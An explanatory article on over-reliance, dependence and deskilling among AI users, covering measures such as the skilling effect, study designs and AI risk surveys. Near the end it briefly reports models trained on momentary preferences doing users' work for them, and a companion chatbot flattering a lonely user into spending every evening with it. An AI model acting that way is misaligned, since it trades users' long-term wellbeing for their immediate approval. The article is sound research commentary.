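# Over-reliance on AI tools: how people adapt to AI, and when that adaptation harms them

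## What do over-reliance, dependence and deskilling mean, and how are they measured?

Over-reliance on AI means using an AI tool where it is unreliable, or using it so much that one's own abilities suffer. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have asked whether pilots and plant operators lose skills when automation does their work. The same question now arises in offices, schools and private life, because assistants such as ChatGPT take on almost any task that involves text. Even when a tool works well, its users may practise less, check less, or come to need it, and they can end up worse off. Writers often use the terms over-reliance, dependence and deskilling interchangeably for these changes, but the three have different causes and require different evidence.

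### A year with an assistant

Suppose Marta, an analyst at an insurance company, uses an AI assistant every working day for a year. At the start, she writes good reports but cannot program.

Trust is an attitude, such as Marta's expectation that the assistant will be right, while reliance is behaviour, such as pasting its summary of a claim file into a report. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress the difference because either can occur without the other. Marta may trust the assistant and still check the file, or distrust it and paste the summary anyway because the report is due at five.

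If the summary is wrong and she passes it on, she has over-relied. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also count it as over-reliance when people hand over a task they should have kept, and note that people rarely over-rely on purpose. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice.

Marta also lets the assistant keep track of policy clauses she used to remember herself. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work of a task. Offloading often saves time and effort (Trattner, 2026, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*), and it need not harm anyone.

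At the end of the year Marta writes a report alone, and it is worse than the ones she wrote before she had the assistant. This is an example of deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, limits the term to the loss, through disuse, of a skill the person previously had, and adds that each act of delegation may have been reasonable. Marta has also produced dozens of working scripts with the assistant but still cannot write one herself. She never acquired that skill, because the tool did the work through which people learn it. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected AI risks, makes the same distinction between losing skills and failing to gain new ones. The difference matters in practice because Marta can go back to writing her own reports but has no earlier programming skill to refresh.

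Dependence is a state in which a person cannot do without the tool, or feels unable to. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to keep a diary through four working days without chatbots. Several put tasks off until the study was over. One undergraduate said she would never have signed up if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and had little wish to learn how. A junior developer described himself as unable to catch a bug. Oh and colleagues warn against treating that week's difficulties as proof of lost skill, because participants had arranged their work around a tool that is always available, and losing any regular part of a routine disrupts it.

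So Marta could be dependent with her skills intact, or lose a skill without ever missing it. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that over-reliance and what they call overdependence can each arise alone, though they can also reinforce each other. By overdependence they mean a settled pattern of substituting the machine's judgement for one's own.

### Why scores with the tool cannot settle the matter

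Marta's assisted reports may well be better in December than in January, but we can't tell from this whether her own writing improved, stayed the same or declined. Their scores measure her and the assistant together, and a new version of the model could produce the whole improvement.

A drop in scores when an AI tool is taken away does not by itself show deskilling. Trattner, who proposes a protocol for testing AI fact-checking tools, defines the "tool-removal cost" as the gap between performance with and without the tool, at one moment and after the same history of use. He stresses that, despite its name, it measures what the tool currently adds. A useful tool has a large removal cost on the first day, before users could have lost any skill.

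Even that gap is easy to measure badly. In a study Trattner uses as an illustration, 552 American adults practised judging health claims, most of them with an AI assistant. Those who had seen the AI's verdict first during practice later got 88.6% of claims right with the assistant and 69.2% without it. But they always judged the assisted claims first, so the 19-point difference combines the effects of tiredness, practice and losing the assistant.

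Evidence about the user's own ability has to come from an unassisted test, which measures what people can do without the AI. Trattner sets out what a good test needs. The material must be new, or the test measures memory for old answers. The researchers must say which other aids they allow, such as ordinary web search. The test should come some time after the practice, and Trattner gives one to two weeks as an example. The study must also have a comparison group, and the researchers must describe what that group does instead, because "without AI" can mean practising by hand or doing nothing.

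### The skilling effect

The most exact definition of what such a test should estimate comes from a July 2026 paper on clinical and other decision aids. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call the quantity the skilling effect. It is the expected performance without AI after earlier AI use, minus the expected performance had the person never used AI:

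λₜ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ( Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(1, …, 1, 0)) − Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(0, …, 0, 0)) )

N is the number of people in the trial, i is one of them, and t is the occasion of the test. Dᵢₜ is the decision person i makes at t, and Yᵢₜ is the quality of the result, which for a doctor would be the patient's outcome. The strings of ones and zeros record the history of assistance up to and including t, with 1 for a decision made with AI and 0 for one made without. The first term describes a person who had AI on every occasion before t but not at t, and the second describes the same person if they had never had it. Σᵢ sums the differences over everyone, and dividing by N gives the average.

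Nobody can live through both histories, so a trial has to estimate the two terms from different people. It also has to separate λₜ from the help the tool gives while it is switched on. Wang and Baiocchi define three further quantities for this. The immediate effect, δₜ, compares someone who gets AI for the first time at t with someone who has never had it. The habituation effect, Δₜ, compares a long-standing user with a first-time user, both with the AI on. Their sum is the global effect, τₜ, the difference between always having AI and never having it, which most trials implicitly aim to estimate. λₜ excludes the AI's immediate help because neither side has the AI during the test. Since λₜ is not part of τₜ, a tool can improve results every day it is available while its users' own ability falls behind.

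In an invented example, two groups of trainees start at 60 points on an unassisted test. One group works without AI for a year and reaches 70. The other works with AI for the year, then scores 64 when tested without it. The skilling effect is 64 − 70 = −6, although nobody lost any skill. The AI users improved by 4 points, but they learned more slowly than the other group. If both groups were instead experienced staff with nothing left to learn, an effect of −6 would mean that the AI users had lost skill.

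| Invented case | Both groups at the start | Never used AI, at the end | Former AI users, at the end, without AI | Skilling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 60 | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| Experienced staff | 60 | 60 | 54 | −6 |

The effect is the same, but only the experienced staff have deskilled. Wang and Baiocchi read any negative λₜ as a sign of "deskilling", but it can also reflect slower learning. Telling the two apart also requires a comparable test from before the AI arrived. Suppose the trainees in the AI group score 80 with the tool switched on. Removing it lowers their score by 16 points, but only six of those points result from the year of use. The other ten are the advantage the tool gave them over the group that never used it.

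The measured effect of AI use also depends heavily on what the comparison group did. Trattner gives a hypothetical case in which people score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising by hand, and 60% after no further practice. Those who practised with AI do as well as those who practised by hand, and ten points better than those who did not practise further. Reports of "harm" or "no harm" are hard to interpret when they omit the comparison.

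Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating λₜ with a trial that randomly assigns some people to have AI throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to either gain or lose it at staggered dates. At each date, the researchers compare people who have just lost the tool with people who have not yet had it. The more common design, which randomly switches AI on or off for each decision, cannot estimate λₜ without strong assumptions, because every participant soon has a mixed history of decisions made with and without AI. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 took any account of how people's behaviour changes with exposure.

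The staggered design needs more participants, and it assumes that they do not influence one another, but colleagues in a hospital or office do. The formal treatment also covers only tools that give a single recommendation and stay fixed during the trial. Chatbots do neither, though Wang and Baiocchi say the same concepts apply. The subtraction is fairly easy to apply to chatbots, but "the same AI use" is harder to define because every user asks for something different.

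### What each kind of study can show

A randomised trial that gives AI to some newcomers and withholds it from others comes closest to measuring the skilling effect. Such trials are getting harder to run because people who have never used AI are becoming scarce. The alternative is to take AI away from existing users at random. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, using a browser extension to block AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users for either one day or fourteen. This design can show how stopping affects people with established habits. It cannot measure λₜ, because both groups had used AI before, and abilities that faded over two years may take more than two weeks to return.

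Randomisation also keeps groups comparable only if people stay in the study. In the fourteen-day group 85.9% completed the final survey, against 74.3% in the one-day group, perhaps partly because full compliance earned the first group $80 and the second $5.71. If the people who left differed from those who stayed, the remaining groups no longer match, and this may explain part of any difference in their results. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to allow for this and got similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded. The problem is worse in skill studies, because the people who find an unassisted test hardest have the most reason to skip it.

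Before-and-after field studies observe professionals in real work over longer periods than is practical in most experiments, but other things that change during that time can also affect the results. The best-known example compared how often doctors in several centres found precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after AI became routine there, and reported a fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections: the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, there were only nineteen doctors, and other measures of their performance did not significantly decline. Because there was no group of doctors who carried on without AI, nobody can tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway. Studies that follow only AI users have the same problem. Trattner describes a four-week experiment in which people's accuracy on new items, tested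 just after they had used AI, declined from week to week. That experiment also had no group working without AI over the same weeks.

Service outages take AI away from all users at once, at times they did not choose. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of outages, with 709 disruptions of between one hour and a day that could affect software developers, and matched it with records of automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to about two thirds of its normal level, then rebounded on the third day, while programs already in operation kept trading. This is good evidence that developers build with AI, but little evidence of whether they could build without it, because a sensible developer who expects the service back by evening will wait, and the registry cannot show who switched to another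 provider.

Performance does not always fall during an outage. Wu cites a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that customer-support agents kept their faster pace when their assistant went down after months of use, which suggests that they had learned something from it. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was in effect a longer outage. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that a study of the ban found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, and an improvement among the less experienced. The study covered too short a period for skills to recover or decay very far. Short interruptions are also flawed evidence because people who had counted on help may plan their time badly once it vanishes, and do worse for a few hours than people who never expected any.

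Felt dependence is a feeling, so surveys are the natural way to study it. Oh and colleagues chose their participants with one such questionnaire, the LLM-D12. Surveys are poor evidence of skill, however. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not notice how far their skills have decayed, and that those who do notice often play it down. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a survey in three waves, infers "skill erosion" largely from how confident people said they were of solving and checking problems, but people would give the same answers if they had become more realistic about their abilities rather than less skilled. Self-reports can mislead even about how much people use AI. Two weeks after their experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that the fourteen-day group reported using AI significantly less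 than the one-day group, but the usage logs that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference.

Brain recordings have drawn much attention since Kosmyna and colleagues recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays with and without AI. These recordings show activity during the task. We would expect less of it in someone who hands part of the work to a machine, just as we would expect a lower heart rate in someone who takes the lift than in someone who climbs the stairs. A later test without AI is needed to find out whether that person has become a weaker writer.

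When a study tests people after taking the AI away, the length of the delay affects how the result can be interpreted. Many experiments give the test within minutes, when participants who have just lost the AI may be annoyed, or less warmed up than people who have been working alone for half an hour. A drop in performance at that point is real but may be gone a week later. A single delayed test also doesn't establish that an effect lasts for months.

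### Measuring over-reliance within a task

In the narrow sense, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Measuring it doesn't require a long follow-up, and researchers have done so far more often than they have measured skill. Usually, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The researchers know the correct answers and make sure some of the advice is wrong. The simplest measure is the share of wrong advice that participants follow.

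That share combines answers that were wrong from the start with correct answers that people abandoned after seeing the AI's advice. Suppose a participant gets wrong advice on 20 questions. On 5 of them, her first answer is already wrong and she keeps it. On the other 15, she is right at first but switches to the AI's answer on 6. She finishes with 11 wrong answers out of 20, an over-reliance rate of 55%, but she abandoned a correct answer only 6 times in 15. About half the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. Relative self-reliance is how often someone who was right at first keeps that answer despite wrong advice, here 9 times out of 15, or 60%. Relative AI reliance is how often someone who was wrong at first switches to correct advice. A good user scores high on both, while a user who always follows the advice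 scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

Other common measures don't account for whether answers are correct. The agreement fraction is how often the final answer matches the AI's, and the switch fraction is how often people change their answer after seeing the advice. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is how far someone moves towards the AI's figure, as a fraction of the distance from their first guess. A person who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of one half. These measures describe the AI's influence, so whether a high value is a good sign depends on whether the AI is right.

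These measures suit a tool that gives one answer to one question, but chatbots seldom work that way. Marta may take the assistant's outline, rewrite its argument, and keep one invented citation. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that agreement and switching have no clear meaning in such a case, or in personal advice, where there is often no correct answer. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text survives into the final version, planting errors to see who catches them, recording whether people open the sources, and asking days or weeks later whether the outcome was good. Planting errors looks the most useful, because keeping a lot of the AI's text isn't a problem when the text is good.

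In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, often doing tasks in which they had no expertise and little at stake. Their error rates may not apply to doctors or lawyers. Few of the studies track reliance over time, so most cannot show whether people check a tool's output less in their tenth month of using it than in their first.

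Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call for research on that longer scale. The controlled studies of chatbot use they cite as examples lasted three to twelve weeks, and participants knew that researchers were reading their conversations. Companies' logs cover longer periods and more natural behaviour, but outside researchers can seldom see them, and the logs cannot by themselves show whether chatbot use caused a change. Simulating users with a language model avoids exposing anyone to harm, but the simulated users drift into unrealistic behaviour over long stretches and cannot reveal risks absent from the model's training data. Mitchell and colleagues want shared long-term records of conversations, linked to measures of what happens to the people. Ibrahim and colleagues add that evidence of harm is thin partly because valid measures are missing. That is a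 fair reason to develop such measures, but we can't assume what the results will be.

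## Why treat human adaptation to AI as a risk separate from AI behaviour?

Most AI safety work concerns AI behaviour, which means what a system outputs or does, including its errors. Developers can run a model and read its output to find false statements, help with making weapons or attempts at deception. Some researchers argue that such tests miss a separate kind of harm. People change their habits when they get a useful tool, and some of those changes help immediately but leave them worse off later. Such a change is called a maladaptive adaptation, and it can happen even when the AI has done nothing wrong.

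### The argument in five steps

1. An AI tool can be accurate, follow its users' instructions, and come from a developer who means well.
2. People still respond to it by practising less and checking less. Both take effort, and when the tool is nearly always right, neither seems to gain them anything.
3. Skills that people don't practise fade, and beginners never build them. The results stay good as long as the tool keeps working, so nobody notices.
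4. The loss shows when the tool fails, when someone withdraws it, or when a person has to judge whether its output is any good.
5. A test of the model alone records only the model's outputs. By step 1 those are fine, so the test cannot find the harm.

Steps 2 and 3 are claims about people that may hold for some tasks but not others. Step 5 doesn't depend on the size of the effect. If two trainees receive the same correct script from an AI, and one works out why it runs while the other pastes it in, any test that scores the AI's outputs will give both conversations the same mark.

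A more accurate model can still lead to more errors in finished work if its users catch fewer of its mistakes. The share of a model's answers that end up as errors in finished work is e × (1 − c), where e is the model's error rate and c is the share of its errors that users catch. In a hypothetical case, a model is wrong 10% of the time and users catch 80% of its errors, so 2% of its answers end up as errors in the finished work. Its successor is wrong only 4% of the time, but users trust it more and catch only 25% of its errors, so the share rises to 3%. The developer's tests would show a large improvement even though the finished work got worse. Users would have to catch at least half of the new model's errors to keep the finished work from getting worse.

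### Two lawyers

Suppose Paul, a lawyer, asks an AI assistant for precedents and files a brief citing a case that the assistant made up. Real lawyers have done this. One expert in a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, thought a single such brief could easily cost $10,000. The harm requires both a model error and a missed check, so either a model that never invented cases or a few minutes spent checking a legal database would have prevented it.

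Ruth's citations, on the other hand, are all real and relevant. She has used the same assistant for three years and reads what it finds, but she can no longer trace a line of precedent herself. This doesn't show in her briefs, but it does when her opponent raises an unfamiliar case at a hearing, or when a trainee asks her whether the assistant has missed something. She could still check that a cited case exists, but she would struggle to notice if the most important one were missing. A more accurate assistant would not help Ruth, and might weaken her research skills further by giving her even less reason to search.

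Unlike Paul's mistake, Ruth's loss leaves no court record, so the argument is hard to confirm or refute. Anyone can claim that a harm without visible signs is widespread. Testing lawyers like Ruth without AI is a way to check. If the tests show that the skilling effect is zero, step 3 is wrong for legal research.

### From enfeeblement to everyday tools

The fear of depending too much on machines is older than AI. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and depend on a machine for everything, and they die when it breaks down. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called this danger enfeeblement. He worried that people would stop learning how their civilisation works once machines could run it for them.

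These versions concern machines far more capable than a chatbot that drafts reports. More recent ones start from tools people already have. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Its example is a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry however good the harvest is. By this definition, people can lose control of what they care about without any AI gaining it, and even when the AI is far less capable than a superintelligence. Control also requires enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Ruth achieves her goals on ordinary days, but she is less able to cope when something goes wrong.

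Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that, as they accept, it has been possible for a long time. Their account explains how harm can occur without a misbehaving AI, but it gives no reason to think that AI is worse in this respect than older tools. Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole economies and states, under the name "gradual disempowerment".

### How neglected is the risk?

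In *Brainrot*, Ilias Chalkidis and Anders Søgaard argue that newspapers and academics worry a great deal about deskilling and addiction, but AI developers hardly study them. They searched the technical documents of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. The documents covered discrimination and hate speech from the beginning and gave more attention to cyberattacks and weapons later, but they hardly mentioned deskilling or addiction.

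They also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Of some 18,000 papers in 2025, they found 10 on cognitive and mental health. Across all four years, they found only two on addiction, one of them from 2023, and none on deskilling. Comparing the 10 with all 18,000 papers somewhat overstates the neglect, because only about half of those papers concerned generative AI and slightly more than 2,000 concerned AI safety. But 10 is still only about 0.5% of the safety papers.

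A keyword search can miss relevant work. The published keywords for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so a paper about "skill formation" or "critical thinking" would not match unless its abstract also contained one of them. The keywords for addiction included "over-reliance" with a hyphen, so a literal search would miss "overreliance", the spelling Ibrahim and colleagues use in their title. Chalkidis and Søgaard had too many papers to check by hand, so they used narrower terms to avoid false matches, which also makes it easier to miss real ones. They say they care about the general trend, not the precise numbers.

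The choice of conferences probably matters more. Researchers who study how people use software often publish at conferences on human-computer interaction, and those who study learning or medicine have their own journals. For evidence of the harm, *Brainrot* cites a survey of critical thinking among office workers, published at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, and the colonoscopy study, published in a gastroenterology journal. The search did cover one broader conference, FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and the results there were similar. The counts are good evidence that people who build and test models seldom study deskilling, but they cannot show that nobody studies it.

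Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why the risks of human adaptation are neglected, including legal duties, commercial incentives and the industry's influence on academic research. They admit that the list rests heavily on their own perception. The most convincing reason is that some harms are easier to identify than others. A rater can recognise a hateful sentence by reading it, but can't tell from any single answer that a user has lost a skill.

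Large companies don't say much about over-reliance either. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Over-reliance was not among them. But 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, and almost none mentioned the concentration of power, which experts rate as one of the most severe. Since companies say little about most AI risks, their silence on over-reliance is weak evidence of how they regard it.

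This risk has received some attention. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes a requirement to "Limit Over-reliance and Deskilling". Organisations should specify when staff should question or verify AI output, and avoid interfaces that encourage hasty approval. To limit deskilling, they should provide training in what AI and people can and cannot do, and periodically review how far staff rely on the system. An organisation could do all of this without finding out what its staff can still do unaided.

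### Over-reliance in lists of AI risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a widely cited classification, does include over-reliance. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists into 24 types, two of which concern people's interaction with AI. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers people who rely on an AI in a medical emergency when they shouldn't, people who become emotionally dependent on one, and people whose trust a fraudster exploits. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers the delegation of key decisions. It also mentions that people might become "cognitively enfeebled", the closest either description comes to deskilling. Someone who looks up over-reliance in this scheme will therefore find several problems with different causes, but may not find the one Ruth has.

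Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by cause. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. About a fifth went into "Other", which covers risks that arise between people and AI as well as risks whose source is unclear. A skill that fades while someone relies on an AI's correct answers for years fits best there, because it can fade without either the user or the tool making a mistake. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that dividing causes into human and AI is a simplification, and that existing lists of risks rarely explain how the two interact.

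Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about the same 24 types of risk in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts give their ratings, see the other experts' ratings and anonymous reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated harm over the next five years, assuming governments and companies carried on as they were. Separately, all the experts could choose the three risks that worried them most. Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 by severity but 8th by concern.

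Saeri and colleagues suggest that people outside the field may find this risk especially salient, or that the severity scale did not capture everything the experts cared about. The scale supports the second explanation. It covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, damage to infrastructure, financial loss, and violations of privacy and civil rights, but not loss of skill or damage to mental health. An expert who expected millions of people to lose the ability to write a clear letter would have had to rate this as a financial loss or a violation of rights. Five years may also be too short for a slow change to become severe. One participant wrote that over-reliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing".

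Even so, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, above 5% for each of the 24 risks, including over-reliance. This figure deserves little weight because the participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. They were also rating the whole mixed category, so we can't tell from either ranking what they would have said about deskilling alone.

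### Adaptation as a protection

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" in almost the opposite sense, to mean changes that reduce the harm from AI while the technology and its spread stay the same. Such changes can make a harmful use less likely, defend against it, or limit the damage afterwards. For example, a company facing criminals who use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails can keep its staff's contact details private, teach staff to recognise such emails, and put misleading documents on its servers so that a thief learns less. The paper cites as a precedent the fall in pedestrian deaths in Britain, which was partly due to speed limits and road safety campaigns.

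The effect of an AI system depends on how people change around it. Their adaptation can be protective, leaving them better off, or maladaptive, leaving them worse off, and it can be hard to tell which is happening. Suppose a company buys an AI filter that stops nearly every fraudulent email. The filter is a defence, but if staff stop reading their emails critically, the company has weakened another defence and will find this out only when a fraudulent email gets past the filter. The threats that Bernardi and colleagues discuss include a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, which starts with growing reliance.

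### Calculators, search engines and satellite navigation

People have made similar predictions about many earlier tools, and much of the evidence collected in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* is against those predictions. Plato condemned writing because he thought people would rely on it for what they ought to do in their own minds, yet hardly anyone now thinks literacy has made humanity less intelligent.

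The evidence on calculators is more direct. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' ability to carry out operations and solve problems. The earlier one, Hembree and Dessart (1986), found an exception in the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hinder average pupils' pencil-and-paper skills. The later one, Ellington (2003), found clear gains when pupils could also use the calculator in the test, and mixed results but no sign of harm when they could not. On this evidence, calculators in class generally did no harm to pupils' own skills and sometimes helped.

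In a well-known 2011 experiment on search engines, Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up again. Parts of the experiment have repeatedly failed to replicate, so it is weak evidence either way.

In a meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin (2025) of 57 studies on technology use in general, covering more than 400,000 older adults, those who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This counts against the idea that using devices causes cognitive decline, but people already in decline may also give up on new devices, which would produce the same pattern. Most of these people had also learned to write, calculate and find their way before the devices existed, so the result cannot show what happens to people who never learn these skills.

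Satellite navigation is the main exception. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that habitual users had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. The study is correlational, but it concerns the skill that the device takes over, which is where we would expect a loss to appear first.

This record is a good reason to doubt that AI will make people less intelligent in general, but it is a weaker guide to what will happen to particular skills. Earlier tools mostly took over storage and calculation. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while an assistant can read the question, choose the method and write up the answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* suggests that generative AI might break the pattern for this reason and because it adapts to its user, and rightly calls this a hypothesis with limited support so far. AI also covers a wider range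 of tasks than earlier tools. Someone who gives up long division still practises reasoning in other tasks, but an assistant may be available for those too.

### Does the fault lie in how developers design the models?

Some researchers attribute much of the harm to how developers train models. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google, criticise this method for treating what people like in the moment as a guide to what is good for them over time. They call this narrow focus alignment myopia. A student with a deadline will probably rate a finished paragraph above a question about her argument. If training rewards finished paragraphs, the assistant's readiness to do all the work is itself AI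 behaviour, and it partly causes the student's lack of practice.

Developers can choose whether a model encourages users to think for themselves. In a small demonstration, Chalkidis and Søgaard added one paragraph of instructions to an existing model, DeepSeek V3.2, telling it to protect the user's own thinking. When they asked for a recipe, the model responded with questions instead of the long answer it had given before. They did not test whether anybody learned more as a result, and users in a hurry might have gone elsewhere.

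But training cannot be the whole cause. Satellite navigation systems and autopilots do not learn from their users' approval, yet pilots who rely on autopilot can lose some of the skills they need when it fails. The same output also affects people differently. A working script saves an experienced programmer an hour, but when Marta gets that script, she misses another chance to learn to program. Employers play a part too. One expert in the Delphi study pointed out that firms can ignore even effective safeguards against over-reliance, and may have incentives to do so. Denton and colleagues themselves say that model behaviour is not the only driver of the harms they describe.

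One way to separate the two risks is to imagine changing the model's output while the user's habits stay the same, and then the reverse. Either change would have saved Paul from the invented citation. When a companion chatbot flatters a lonely user into spending every evening with it, changing its output might help a lot. Ruth's decline comes mostly from what she does with correct answers, although an assistant that asked her to search first might have slowed it.

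The line between AI behaviour and human adaptation is therefore a matter of degree, and many harms involve both. The distinction is still useful because even a developer who fully accepts the objection needs evidence about people. To train a model for its users' long-term good, the developer has to know how those users are doing months later, and ratings of single answers don't include that information.

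### When giving up a skill does no harm

Losing a skill doesn't always harm people. Hardly anyone today can shoe a horse, and few people are worse off for it. *Brainrot* similarly allows for adults who know arithmetic but use a calculator. A lower score on an unassisted test therefore reflects a harm only if the person needs the skill or would have wanted to keep it.

One consideration is whether the tool will be available when it is needed. A tourist whose translation app fails can point at the menu, but a doctor in the middle of a procedure cannot wait for the service to come back. A business that has dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand may have to accept whatever price the supplier sets.

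For reliance to be safe, people must also be able to recognise bad output without the skill they have lost. Legal research is riskier to hand over than navigation because a driver soon notices a wrong route, while nothing similar alerts a lawyer to a missing precedent. Denton and colleagues point out that people need expertise to supervise AI effectively, and that using AI may erode this expertise. Not every user has to keep it, however. A law firm could manage with a few people who regularly do research by hand, provided that they see enough of everyone else's work.

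Some skills are needed to learn others. A child who never learns to add will have trouble with algebra even if she always has a calculator, but an adult who already knows algebra can leave the same sums to the calculator and lose nothing important.

It also matters how easily a lost skill can be recovered. Giving up a skill does little harm if a person can relearn it in a weekend, but the decision is close to permanent if relearning takes five years and the people who could teach it have retired. Chin and colleagues observe that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. A manager who can't run the payroll can still run the company, as long as she can hire someone who knows how before the next payday.

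Some abilities also matter to people for their own sake. *Brainrot* cites Avigail Ferdman, who argues for protecting core human capacities, including those to know things, to relate to others and to create. Someone who can no longer write to a grieving friend without help has lost something, even if every letter is kind and well phrased. People will disagree about which abilities to protect, and no experiment can settle the question.

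When all these conditions hold, the person isn't over-relying on AI, and the time saved is simply a gain. But people seldom consider these conditions. Marta never decided to stop writing reports on her own. She accepted help with one paragraph, then with another. Sometimes an employer makes the choice for her by requiring the assistant. The employer then gets faster reports, but Marta has weaker skills when she interviews for her next job.

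## How does ordinary use turn into dependence?

The first paragraph Marta delegated saved her a few minutes and did her no harm. Researchers who worry about dependence think a loop can start there. Getting help takes little effort, so she asks for it more often. She then practises less, and her skill fades or she loses confidence in it. The next report looks harder to write alone, so she delegates more of it and practises less again. People who use chatbots for company may enter a similar loop through attachment, but Marta's loop doesn't require feelings about the machine.

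Each step is plausible, but one weak step is enough to stop the loop. Researchers have mostly tested the steps one at a time, often within a single hour, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### When help is cheap

People use AI even when it gains them little. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants who were asked how they would prefer to do a set of simple tasks chose AI for 33% of them on average. Those who did such tasks with AI available used it on 47%, and there was no evidence that it saved them time or effort. Many people therefore seem to use AI more often, and benefit from it less, than they expect.

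*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly varied the price of AI help. The participants, 124 American graduates, solved puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for twenty minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. In the middle period, one group had no AI, and the other two could click a button to reveal the correct place of one randomly chosen object. The "AI" was a simulation that never made mistakes, so errors could not affect how often people asked for help. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. Each click cost 0.10 points in one group and 0.18 in the other, a difference of about one cent.

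The low-cost group asked for help 6.67 times on average and the high-cost group 3.33 times. The difference is large, but the evidence for it is weak. It is significant only at the 10% level on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. Researchers usually require 5% on a two-sided test. Also, 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did. Price probably affects use, but this experiment cannot show by how much.

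### After the help stopped

Wu and colleagues measured performance as the number of correctly placed objects per minute. All three groups improved from the first test to the last.

| Condition in the middle period | People | Requests for help | Gain in correct objects per minute | Seconds per puzzle in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | none | 1.95 | 92 |
| High-cost help | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 |
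| Low-cost help | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 |

The low-cost group improved by 0.63 objects per minute less than the group without AI. This difference is an estimate of the skilling effect. It is negative because people learned more slowly; no group got worse on average. It too is significant only at the one-sided 10% level. In the final test, the groups were about equally accurate, but the low-cost group was clearly slower. The high-cost group was slightly faster than the group without AI, so there is no sign that occasional help slowed people down. The final test came within minutes, so the difference may not last.

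Wu and colleagues also asked why some people learned less. For each puzzle, they recorded the share of the time a participant worked before first asking for help. Participants who worked alone for a larger share of the time improved more, after adjusting for initial ability, but the number of requests had no detectable relation to improvement. In their statistical model, one extra minute of independent work out of the twenty was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final test. This fits the idea that people learn less because they practise less, and that asking for help does little harm to someone who has tried first.

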